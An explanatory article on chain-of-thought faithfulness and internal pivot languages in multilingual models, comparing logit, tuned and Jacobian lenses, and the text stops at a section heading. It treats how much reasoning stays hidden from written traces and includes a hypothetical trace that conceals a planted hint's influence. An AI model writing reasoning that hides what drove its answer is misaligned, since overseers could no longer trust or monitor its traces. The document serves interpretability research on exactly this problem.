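# What internal pivot languages reveal about chain-of-thought faithfulness

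## Hidden computation, written reasoning and the idea of a pivot language

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding it. Many models write a step-by-step text before they answer, called a chain of thought, written reasoning or a trace. Between reading the input and producing the output, the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which nobody can read directly.

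Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Multilingual models complicate this because a model may read a question, reason and answer in French while its hidden states look more like English. English would then be an internal pivot language, meaning a language that the hidden states resemble between input and output, even though both are in other languages. Following a model through a single word helps show what that would imply for someone who reads the French reasoning and wants to trust it.

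### From a French sentence to its next word

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses the unfinished sentence "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("the boat sailed smoothly on the"). A good next word is "eau" ("water").

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens that includes English, French and Chinese pieces. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. After that, the model works only with vectors, which are not labeled by language.

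The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what is already there. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give the rule for this step. In simpler notation it is

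$$\text{new}_i = \text{old}_i + f(\text{old}_1, \text{old}_2, \dots, \text{old}_i)$$

where $\text{old}_i$ and $\text{new}_i$ are the hidden states at position $i$ before and after the layer. The function $f$, which differs from layer to layer, has two parts. The first, attention, gives a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, then adds up information from all of them in proportion to those weights. At the position of "l'" this can bring in material from "bateau" and "naviguait", so that a state that began as a bare article comes to hold something about boats. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the result at each position separately. Nothing flows from later words to earlier ones.

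After the last layer the model takes the state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each token gets a score, called a logit, which is high when its row and the state point in similar directions. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

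If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 6 for "eau", 5 for "océan" and 2 for "water", their probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

Every hidden state in the stack has the same length as the last one, so a researcher can also use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a state halfway up to see which words already score highest. Researchers can then investigate the question about hidden languages by checking whether "water" scores above "eau" in the middle of the stack.

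### What the written steps add

After the model picks "eau", it appends the token to the sentence and runs the whole stack again on the longer text. The model uses this same loop to write a chain of thought before it gives an answer. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory of transformers (the type of network just described), Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) define a chain of thought as intermediate tokens that the model generates and then receives back as input.

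The loop matters because a single pass has a fixed number of layers. Within the pass, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never back down. If a useful result first appears in layer 60, layer 20 cannot use it, at this position or any later one, unless the model writes it out and reads it back in as a token. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory. This memory is narrow, because a choice among 32,000 tokens carries at most 15 bits, while the state behind the choice consists of thousands of numbers. The rest of that state remains available only to higher layers.

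Complexity theorists have worked out how much the loop adds. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give examples of simple tasks that such a transformer cannot do, such as checking whether two points in a graph are connected. Written steps add almost nothing if their number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If their number grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that with T written steps, a transformer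 of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

Part of the gap in these theorems rests on conjecture, because theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time but nobody has proved it. The theorems also describe what some setting of the weights could compute on inputs of any length, so they do not settle whether a particular trained model needs its written steps for a given school exercise.

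A fixed depth can still be large. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest chain of operations, each waiting on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through a readable step such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations in the smallest model, because attention can add up its contributions in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The operations are elementary ones like additions and multiplications, so 4,490 of them amount to far fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning, but they still leave room for a fair amount of computation that is never written down.

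Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) report in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this hidden depth has grown slowly across open models and closely tracked the number of layers. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that part of OpenAI's Astra runs as a loop. A layer adds depth each time it runs, so counting layers no longer gives the depth of such a model. Sheffield and colleagues quote a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, who says the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

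On a hard enough problem, a standard transformer has to put some of its reasoning into text. On easier problems it may still write its reasoning out, but only because it picked up that tendency in training. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from the necessity on hard problems. When the text is necessary, its tokens must carry information the model uses, but they may not mean to the model what they mean to a reader, and they may leave out something relevant. Korbak and colleagues expect the meanings to match by default, since models learn to use words by predicting human text.

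### Faithfulness and the four questions inside it

The standard definition of faithfulness is older than chains of thought. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They contrast this with plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. A reader cannot detect this problem by reading more carefully, because that only tests how plausible the explanation is.

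Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the computation and loses information, so anyone who looks long enough will find a case where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to chains of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg mostly had in mind explanations that are not part of the computation, such as a heat map over the input or a justification that a second system writes afterwards. A chain of thought differs because the model writes it before the answer and computes the answer with that text in its input, so the text can be part of the cause. That still has to be tested, as Jacovi and Goldberg warn about any method that its designers call inherently interpretable.

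A hypothetical example shows why one test is not enough. A pupil asks a model in French how far a boat is from port after it sails away at 12 kilometres an hour for three hours and then drifts 4 kilometres back. The right answer is 32, but someone has left a stray note above the problem, "answer: 40". The model writes in French that 12 times 3 is 36 and 36 plus 4 is 40, and answers "quarante". Without the note, it subtracts the 4 and answers 32. An investigator could ask four questions about this example.

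| Question | What it asks | In the boat problem |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Which language do the hidden states resemble? | Do the middle layers favour "forty" over "quarante"? |
| Timing | When does the answer form? | Does the hidden state favour 40 before the first word of the trace? |
| Reliance | Does the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Does the answer move if someone changes 36 to 30 in the trace? |
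| Disclosure | Does the text name what influenced the answer? | Does the trace mention the note? |

Suppose the investigator changes 36 to 30 and the model carries on from there, adds 4 and answers 34. The trace passes the test of reliance because the answer follows the text. It fails the test of disclosure because the note led the model to add instead of subtract, and the trace contains no mention of this. Now suppose the model writes "the note gives 40, so the answer is 40", and still answers 40 after the investigator deletes that sentence. The trace correctly identifies the note as the influence, but the answer does not depend on the written sentence. Resck and colleagues make the same point about multilingual research, where tests that corrupt the reasoning and tests that plant a hint can give different results without contradicting each other.

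Timing is a separate question. The hidden state might favour 40 before the trace begins, and the model might still answer 34 once the text leads there, because an early answer can be provisional. Language is separate too. If a middle layer favoured "forty" while the trace read "quarante", we couldn't tell from this whether the French arithmetic was affecting the answer or whether the note appeared in the trace.

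### The pivot hypothesis and its rivals

In the literal form of the pivot hypothesis, the model translates the input into English, works on it in English, and translates the result back, all inside its hidden layers. Wendler and colleagues point to earlier work in which explicitly translating a prompt into English first improved results, and ask whether models do something similar without being told to.

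Schut and colleagues describe three broader possibilities for the space in which hidden states encode meaning, and the boat sentence shows how they differ. If the space is English-centred, the state after "sur l'" encodes the idea of water as a vector closer to "water" than to "eau". This is a weaker claim than literal translation, because the model need not form an English sentence, only concepts that lean towards English. If the space is language-neutral, the idea has the same vector in every language, and that vector favours none of them. If each language has its own space, a French prompt stays in the French space through every layer, and there is no particular reason for "water" to appear.

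French grammar makes the literal version hard to defend in its pure form. The word after "l'" must begin with a vowel sound, so "eau" and "océan" fit but "lac" and "mer" do not, even though a boat can also sail on a lake or a sea. The English words "water", "ocean", "lake" and "sea" do not show which of their French translations begin with a vowel sound. A model that kept only the English would lose this constraint, so it must also keep some information about the French.

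The line between English-centred and language-neutral accounts is also not very sharp. Wendler and colleagues, studying Llama-2, propose a "concept space" that languages share but that lies closer to English than to the others. They would accept English as a pivot in a semantic sense, but not as a stage of word-for-word translation. Schut and colleagues classify this proposal as language-neutral. Much of the disagreement is about how close to English the shared space must be to count as English-centred.

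The main reason to expect a pull toward English is the training data. English makes up 89.7 per cent of Llama-2's corpus, German 0.17 per cent and Chinese 0.13 per cent, or more than 500 English tokens for every German one. All the languages share the same weights, which are trained mostly on English text. A model that learned to convert German or French sentences into the form it already uses for English could reuse what it knows about boats and water, instead of relearning it from far fewer examples.

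That makes an English-centred space plausible but not necessary. German makes up only 0.17 per cent of Llama-2's two-trillion-token corpus, but that is still 3.4 billion tokens, perhaps enough for the model to develop much German-specific machinery. If the argument is right, a model trained on a more even mix of languages should show a weaker pull towards English.

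## Three ways to read hidden layers as words

Testing that prediction, or any other claim about a hidden language, requires a tool that turns a hidden state into words. The three main tools are the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. All three end by applying the model's own unembedding matrix, but they differ in what they do to the state before that step. This difference can change a reading from English to Chinese.

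A model small enough to work by hand shows how. Wendler and colleagues ask Llama-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, where the right answer is 花 ("flower"). Suppose a toy model faces the same task, and halfway up its stack it holds the state (3, 0, 2). The first coordinate measures the concept, positive for flowers and negative for stones. The second measures language, negative for English and positive for Chinese. The third is a flag that means "answer in Chinese". So this state carries a strong flower concept, no language, and a raised flag. The unembedding matrix has three rows:

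| Token | Concept | Language | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 花 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| stone | −1 | 0 | 0 |

No row uses the flag, so it cannot affect a word's score until a later layer moves it into another coordinate.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens with a simple trick: treat a middle state as if it were the last one. In symbols,

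$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies to its final state anyway. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the trick assumes. The real model adds the updates of all the remaining layers to $h$ before it reads out a word, and the logit lens sets those updates to zero. The method has nothing to fit and needs no data.

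In the toy model (leaving out the rescaling), "flower" scores 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 3. The same calculation gives 1.8 for 花 and −3 for "stone". After the softmax, "flower" gets 0.77, 花 gets 0.23 and "stone" gets almost nothing. The lens gives an English word even though the state's language coordinate is zero. "Flower" scores higher than 花 only because its row has a larger concept coordinate.

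Wendler and colleagues use a similar three-dimensional sketch to explain how English readings could arise in Llama-2. They suggest that English tokens have a stronger concept component because the model was trained on so much English. If so, an English word at the top of the list shows that the state lies closer to that word's row than to its Chinese counterpart's, but not that the state contains anything specifically English. They also point out that the logit lens cannot detect any part of a state at right angles to the token rows. In the toy model, that part is the flag, which the later layers need in order to answer in Chinese.

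When nostalgebraist tried the trick on the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 48 layers, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better ones. After "an aut", for example, the guesses shifted from "oreceptor" to "oregressive". It is a little surprising that the trick works, and nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it does. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

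Neither reason guarantees that the logit lens will work. As nostalgebraist notes, a network could rotate its vectors in every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. So when the lens produces no sensible word for a layer, the layer may still represent the concept in different coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, three families of open models. In BLOOM and OPT, the top word in more than half the layers was often the token the model had most recently read. Even where the lens's readings look sensible, they can be biased. Averaged over a large body of text, the lens gives some tokens more probability than the model's final layer does. For most layers of one GPT-Neo model, this bias was 4 or 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia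 model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

A bias of that size is worrying for a question about languages, because a lens that overrated common English tokens everywhere would show English in the middle layers regardless of what the model was doing there.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two causes. The updates that the logit lens sets to zero are not zero on average, so the lens feeds the unembedding matrix a kind of vector it never normally receives. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer, and a few of them vary so much that they can swamp the rest. The tuned lens therefore corrects the state first:

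$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $A_\ell$ is a matrix that re-mixes the coordinates, and $b_\ell$ is a constant vector that stands in for the missing updates. The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so that the lens's probabilities $q$ come as close as possible to the probabilities $p$ that the model ends up with. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

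$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions match. For most models, Belrose and colleagues fitted the lens on text from the same source as the model's training data but held back from it. They used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or some 65 million tokens. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and with far less bias. It also picked up directions that the model uses: when they erased the directions that mattered most to the lens, the model's own output tended to change disproportionately too.

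The toy model always ends up writing Chinese when the flag is up, so the best correction for a tuned lens is to copy the flag into the language coordinate. The corrected state is (3, 2, 2), which gives scores of 2 for "flower" and 3.8 for 花. The probabilities become 0.14 and 0.86, so the same hidden state now reads as Chinese.

If 0.14 and 0.86 are also the toy model's final probabilities, the logit lens was off by about 1.3 bits, and training the tuned lens removed the whole error. But that error was the evidence that the middle state favours "flower". Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason. They were testing whether the model goes through English before reaching a non-English word, and training a lens to predict the non-English word would "optimize away" the signs of English.

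In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found the same problem outside translation. They compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company, Anthropic, using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way up, with "Mars" lower on its list, if it appeared at all. They describe this as the tuned lens's tendency to "skip ahead" to the output.

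A reading that skips ahead is still relevant to the question of timing, because it shows that a simple map can predict the answer from the state. In the toy model, 花 is predictable halfway through the layers because the concept and the flag are both present. The tuned lens cannot show whether the model has already combined them.

An early prediction can contain even less information about the particular state. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, $A_\ell$ had almost no effect, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens because of the constant $b_\ell$. Since $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the improvement came from how common each token is in general rather than from the particular state.

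### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a lens that corrects for drifting coordinates without learning to predict the output. Their answer, published in July 2026, is to ask what happens downstream if someone nudges the state. Changing one coordinate of a middle state very slightly moves every coordinate of the final state by some amount. A table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix. It covers the current position and also later ones, because attention carries information forward. The J-lens uses the average of many such tables:

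$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{all prompts, all pairs } t \le t'}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

In this formula $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the state at the last layer $L$ and the same or a later position $t'$. The reading is then

$$\text{JLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

With $J_\ell$ equal to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens again.

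The researchers fitted the lens by computing derivatives, not by training it to match a target. For each prompt, they ran the model forward once and then worked backwards from each coordinate of the final state. They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data, though a lens fitted on as few as 10 sequences was better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts. For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

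The method averages across many contexts because a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use of it. Averaging is meant to keep the general tendency. The output is a ranked list of words that the hidden state would tend to make the model write, now or later, across those contexts.

The toy model shows why this can differ from the tuned lens. Suppose that its later layers copy the flag into the language coordinate only in translation prompts, which make up a tenth of the text, and that the flag is zero everywhere else. The tuned lens still learns to copy the flag in full, since a raised flag always leads to Chinese. But nudging the flag has an effect in only a tenth of contexts, so the average rate of change is 0.1:

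$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the state by this matrix moves just 0.2 into the language coordinate.

| Lens | State after correction | flower | 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (3, 0, 2) | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Tuned lens | (3, 2, 2) | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| J-lens | (3, 0.2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The J-lens avoids skipping ahead only to the extent that the model's remaining computation varies from one context to the next. If the later layers copied the flag in every context, the average derivative would be 1, and the J-lens would give 花 a probability of 0.86 as well.

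On the Mars prompt in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", at layers where the logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small", the J-lens and logit lens both showed the English words "opposite" and "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, while the tuned lens ranked the answer first from early on. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered the most intermediates and the tuned lens the fewest. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues count in its favour.

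They also say that the logit lens captures much of the same content in the upper layers and remains very useful in practice. This matters for the older multilingual studies because most of their evidence would be suspect if the two lenses disagreed in those layers.

Outsiders cannot fit a J-lens to Claude because its weights are private, but they can use the method on open models. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for inspecting models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

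### The J-space and what it leaves out

In the J-lens, each token's direction in the space of hidden states is its row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. In the toy model, the direction for 花 is (0.6, 1, 0.1), which is its old row plus a small sensitivity to the flag. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the rescaling step omitted from the toy example. This step divides every token's score by the same positive number, so it can change the probabilities but not the ranking, which depends only on how far the state points along each token's direction.

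Gurnee and colleagues then ask how much of a state these directions can account for. A model has many more tokens than coordinates, so an unrestricted mixture of token directions could reproduce practically any state, and the question would have no interesting answer. They therefore allow only a few directions at a time and only positive amounts of each:

$$h \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_k v_k, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad k \le 25$$

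where $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the directions of $k$ tokens. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a short sum can produce. The limit of 25 is a choice, but not a random one: in the middle layers, the median number of token directions active above chance was about 25.

Their larger claim is that the J-space works like the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small shared store that many brain processes can read. The pivot question depends on what the J-space misses, whether or not that comparison holds.

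The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance among hidden states. Even if every active token in it were English, those tokens would describe only a small part of the information in those states. The rest includes much low-level information about grammar and bookkeeping, which might well be specific to the language of the text. The J-space can still affect the output, since swapping one concept for another inside it often changes the model's answer.

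All three lenses can also show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. This limit affects some languages more than others. Wendler and colleagues chose Chinese test words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, but only 55 per cent of their French words, 43 per cent of their German words and 13 per cent of their Russian words were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. When a Russian word is split into several tokens, a lens can show at best the first one, while the English word appears whole. This alone could explain some of the apparent pull towards English.

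Gurnee and colleagues try two extensions. One builds a direction for each word or short phrase on a preset list, and the other trains a second model to propose phrases. They suspect both could be improved, and they report that the first shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

A list of words also has no grammar, so it does not show how the model relates "spider", "legs" and "eight", which may all be active at once. For the same reason, no lens can confirm the literal version of the pivot hypothesis. We would expect a lens to show "opposite" and "big" whether the model had composed an English sentence or had only activated two concepts that lie near English words.

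The first third of the layers remains mostly unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that the average derivative cannot pick up. They also report that they cannot make sense of some readings in the middle layers, and that they have not measured how often this happens.

### What an average derivative measures

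The J-lens has a simple formula, but it is less obvious why averaging derivatives should reveal concepts. Two groups offered conflicting mathematical explanations in the months after the lens was released.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published in August, compare the J-lens with ordinary linear regression. Let $y$ be the average of the final-layer states at the current and later positions. The matrix that best predicts $y$ from a middle state $h$, in the sense of the smallest squared error, is

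$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

where Cov stands for covariance, a measure of how quantities vary together. A theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve, then the average derivative $J_\ell$ equals $W^*$ exactly. On this view the J-lens is approximately the best linear forecast of the model's future final states.

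If the Gaussian condition held, the J-lens would also be a regression, only with a different target. That would blur the contrast Gurnee and colleagues draw between their lens, which they call causal, and the tuned lens, which they call correlational. The condition fails in the toy model, where the flag is 2 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest. Regression copies the flag in full, with a slope of 1, while the average derivative is 0.1.

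Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. They also account for a second error, which occurs because a linear map cannot exactly reproduce a nonlinear function. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which would help explain why the J-lens fails in early layers.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (October 2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues think it is a mistake to start from the Gaussian assumption. Hidden states in transformers have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the others. The difference in the lenses' behaviour gives this view some support. If the J-lens were close to a regression in the middle layers, we would expect it to skip "Mars" more often than it does. But the tuned lens also has a different target, the next token alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect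 of the Gaussian assumption.

Ostrow and colleagues start from a different worry, that an average of matrices may not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. They found such a mismatch in four open models. To work out what survives the averaging, they take a direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and split the strength of the lens's response to it into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

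The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect of a nudge along $v$ on final states. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ and the context coherence $\rho_c$ both run from 0 to 1. Lag coherence is high when the effect stays the same from one later position to the next, and context coherence is high when it stays the same across contexts. If a nudge moves the final state by +1 in half of all contexts and by −1 in the other half, the effect has an average size of 1 but a context coherence of 0, so $v$ doesn't show up in the lens, however much the model relies on it.

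None of the three factors involves variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the averaging can explain any share of the variance, so the 10 per cent ceiling is consistent with their theory. They tested the theory by training two-layer transformers on sequences driven by three hidden variables, whose persistence and regularity they controlled. The J-lens generally picked out the variables in the predicted order. Nobody has yet checked whether the theory predicts what the J-lens finds in a full-sized language model.

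If it does carry over, the J-lens should show a passage's topic and language clearly, because both stay fixed over many words. Information that changes from word to word should show up more weakly, including the need for a vowel sound after "l'" in the boat sentence. A J-lens could then return "water" and "French" but miss the detail that rules out "lac". Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of modified lenses that favour fast-changing information, but so far they have tried them only on their toy task.

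Yan and colleagues add a caution about the average. They measured how strongly each position affects itself and each later one, and found that a small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour, so part of the J-lens readout is just the next few tokens. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or gather information from many earlier ones.

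When Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, the known intermediate concept appeared in more places. On the multilingual prompts, the average number of layer-and-position combinations with the concept among the top ten words rose from 40 to 48. Removing the link from each position to itself weakened both the concepts and the next-word predictions, although it should have removed only the predictions. They describe the work as unfinished, and these tests cover a single model. For now, the J-lens alone does not show whether an English word in a reading is a concept the model is working with or a word it is about to write.

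## The English stage in the middle layers

In February 2024, Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether Llama-2 passes through English when it translates a word between two other languages. They tested the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions. Llama-2 was a likely place to find an English stage, if one exists, because its training data was overwhelmingly English.

They needed prompts with only one sensible next word, and that word had to belong clearly to one language. Most tokens don't meet the second condition: "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. They settled on three tasks:

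- **Translation.** The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, and breaks off where its translation should start.
- **Repetition.** The format is the same, but each line has the same Chinese word twice.
- **Cloze.** The model fills in the missing word in a short definition, after two solved examples.

The main word list had 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, each a single token with a single-token English counterpart. At each layer, the probability of Chinese is the probability that the lens gives to the correct Chinese token, and the probability of English is the probability it gives to the English counterpart. As a check, the researchers repeated everything with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after dropping any that began with the same token as the English version.

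### Three phases in Llama-2

In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases.

| Layers | Entropy | Leading language | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, entropy would be about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens gives almost no information about which token is likely. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

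The smaller models showed the same pattern on translation and cloze prompts. Neither the English nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and jumped in the last five layers.

Wendler and colleagues also mapped the hidden states, placing them near the tokens to which the lens gave high probability. In German-to-Chinese translation, the states passed through a cluster of English tokens before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones. This suggests that the middle layers raise the probability of English words in general, as well as that of the right answer's English translation.

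The results of the repetition task were less consistent. In German, French and Russian, the English word still came first, which is odd for a task that only requires copying. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt before it can tell that it should copy. In Chinese, the probability of the correct word rose together with that of its English counterpart, or even faster. They think tokenization may be the reason, since all the Chinese words had their own token and many of the words in the other languages did not.

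### Concepts that lean towards English

Token energy, the last column of the table, is the main reason why Wendler and colleagues did not conclude that Llama-2 works in English. It measures how much of a hidden state points in directions that matter for choosing the next word. The calculation starts with the cosine of the angle between the state and each token's row in the unembedding matrix, which is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Wendler and colleagues square these cosines, average them over all tokens, and divide the result by the average squared cosine between the token rows. Token energy is the square root of that ratio. A state with a token energy of 100 per cent is as close to the token rows as they are to one another.

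The toy model from the previous section shows that a state can have low token energy and still give a clear reading. Its state (3, 0, 2) has a token energy of 91 per cent, and the logit lens gives "flower" a probability of 0.77. If we raise the last coordinate, the flag for "answer in Chinese", from 2 to 12, the token energy drops to 27 per cent. The lens still gives "flower" 0.77, because no token's row uses the flag.

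Layers 41 to 70 of Llama-2 have this same combination of a confident English reading and low token energy. If the model had translated the word into English and were about to output it, we would expect the energy to be about as high as in the last ten layers, where the model prepares to output the Chinese word. The energy stays at 20 per cent, so most of the state must be doing something other than picking an English word.

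Wendler and colleagues propose that the first phase combines tokens into larger units of meaning. The second works with concepts, along with information about context and the target language, and the third turns the concept into a word and discards the rest. They suggest that English words appear in the second phase because the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, and they describe the model's lingua franca as "concepts biased toward English".

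The energy measurement shows that a large part of the state lies outside the directions that select words, which supports the negative half of this conclusion. It is weaker evidence for the positive half, because that part could hold grammar or position as easily as abstract concepts. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how the concept space is structured. They also used very simple tasks and had results for only one family of models, apart from initial evidence that Mistral-7B behaves the same way.

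### Whole sentences in four models

A year later, in February 2025, Schut and colleagues moved from single words to open-ended text. Llama-3.1-70B continued their sentence about a boat with "eau au calme du lac. Le soleil", and the logit lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote their French equivalents. It did not show English words for "du" or "le".

They then had four models write 720 sentences each. They counted each word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the words that the lens decoded from the hidden layers. Nouns and verbs often met this test, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, the latter a model built for 23 languages.

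That split would explain how a model can still follow the vowel rule after "l'", because the content words lean towards English while the grammar stays French. But the test itself may produce some of the split. A noun like "lac" has an obvious English equivalent to look for, while "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", or sometimes to none.

The share of routed words differed a lot between models. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because it has no homographs (words spelled the same in both languages) with English. When the lens shows "water" in a Dutch sentence, for example, the word could be either Dutch or English. Schut and colleagues marked the portion of each result that such words could explain.

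| Model | Languages in training | Mandarin among them? | Tokens per Mandarin test word | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | No | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | No | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | No | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | Yes | 1.47 | 41% |

These figures partly address the concern that English only seems to dominate because English words have their own tokens. Gemma and Aya split Mandarin words into about the same number of tokens, yet Gemma routed far more of those words through English. Tokenization therefore can't explain the gap between those two models, although it may still inflate the figures for all four models.

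The ranking follows the number of training languages, as expected if training data is the cause. But Schut and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain everything, because French and German are well represented in both Mixtral and Llama, yet Mixtral routed more words through English than Llama did. They suggest that smaller models may lean on English more because they have less room for separate representations. Their own results fit this poorly, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and routed the fewest words, and Mixtral has more parameters than Llama in total, though it uses only some of them for each token.

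### Steering with English vectors

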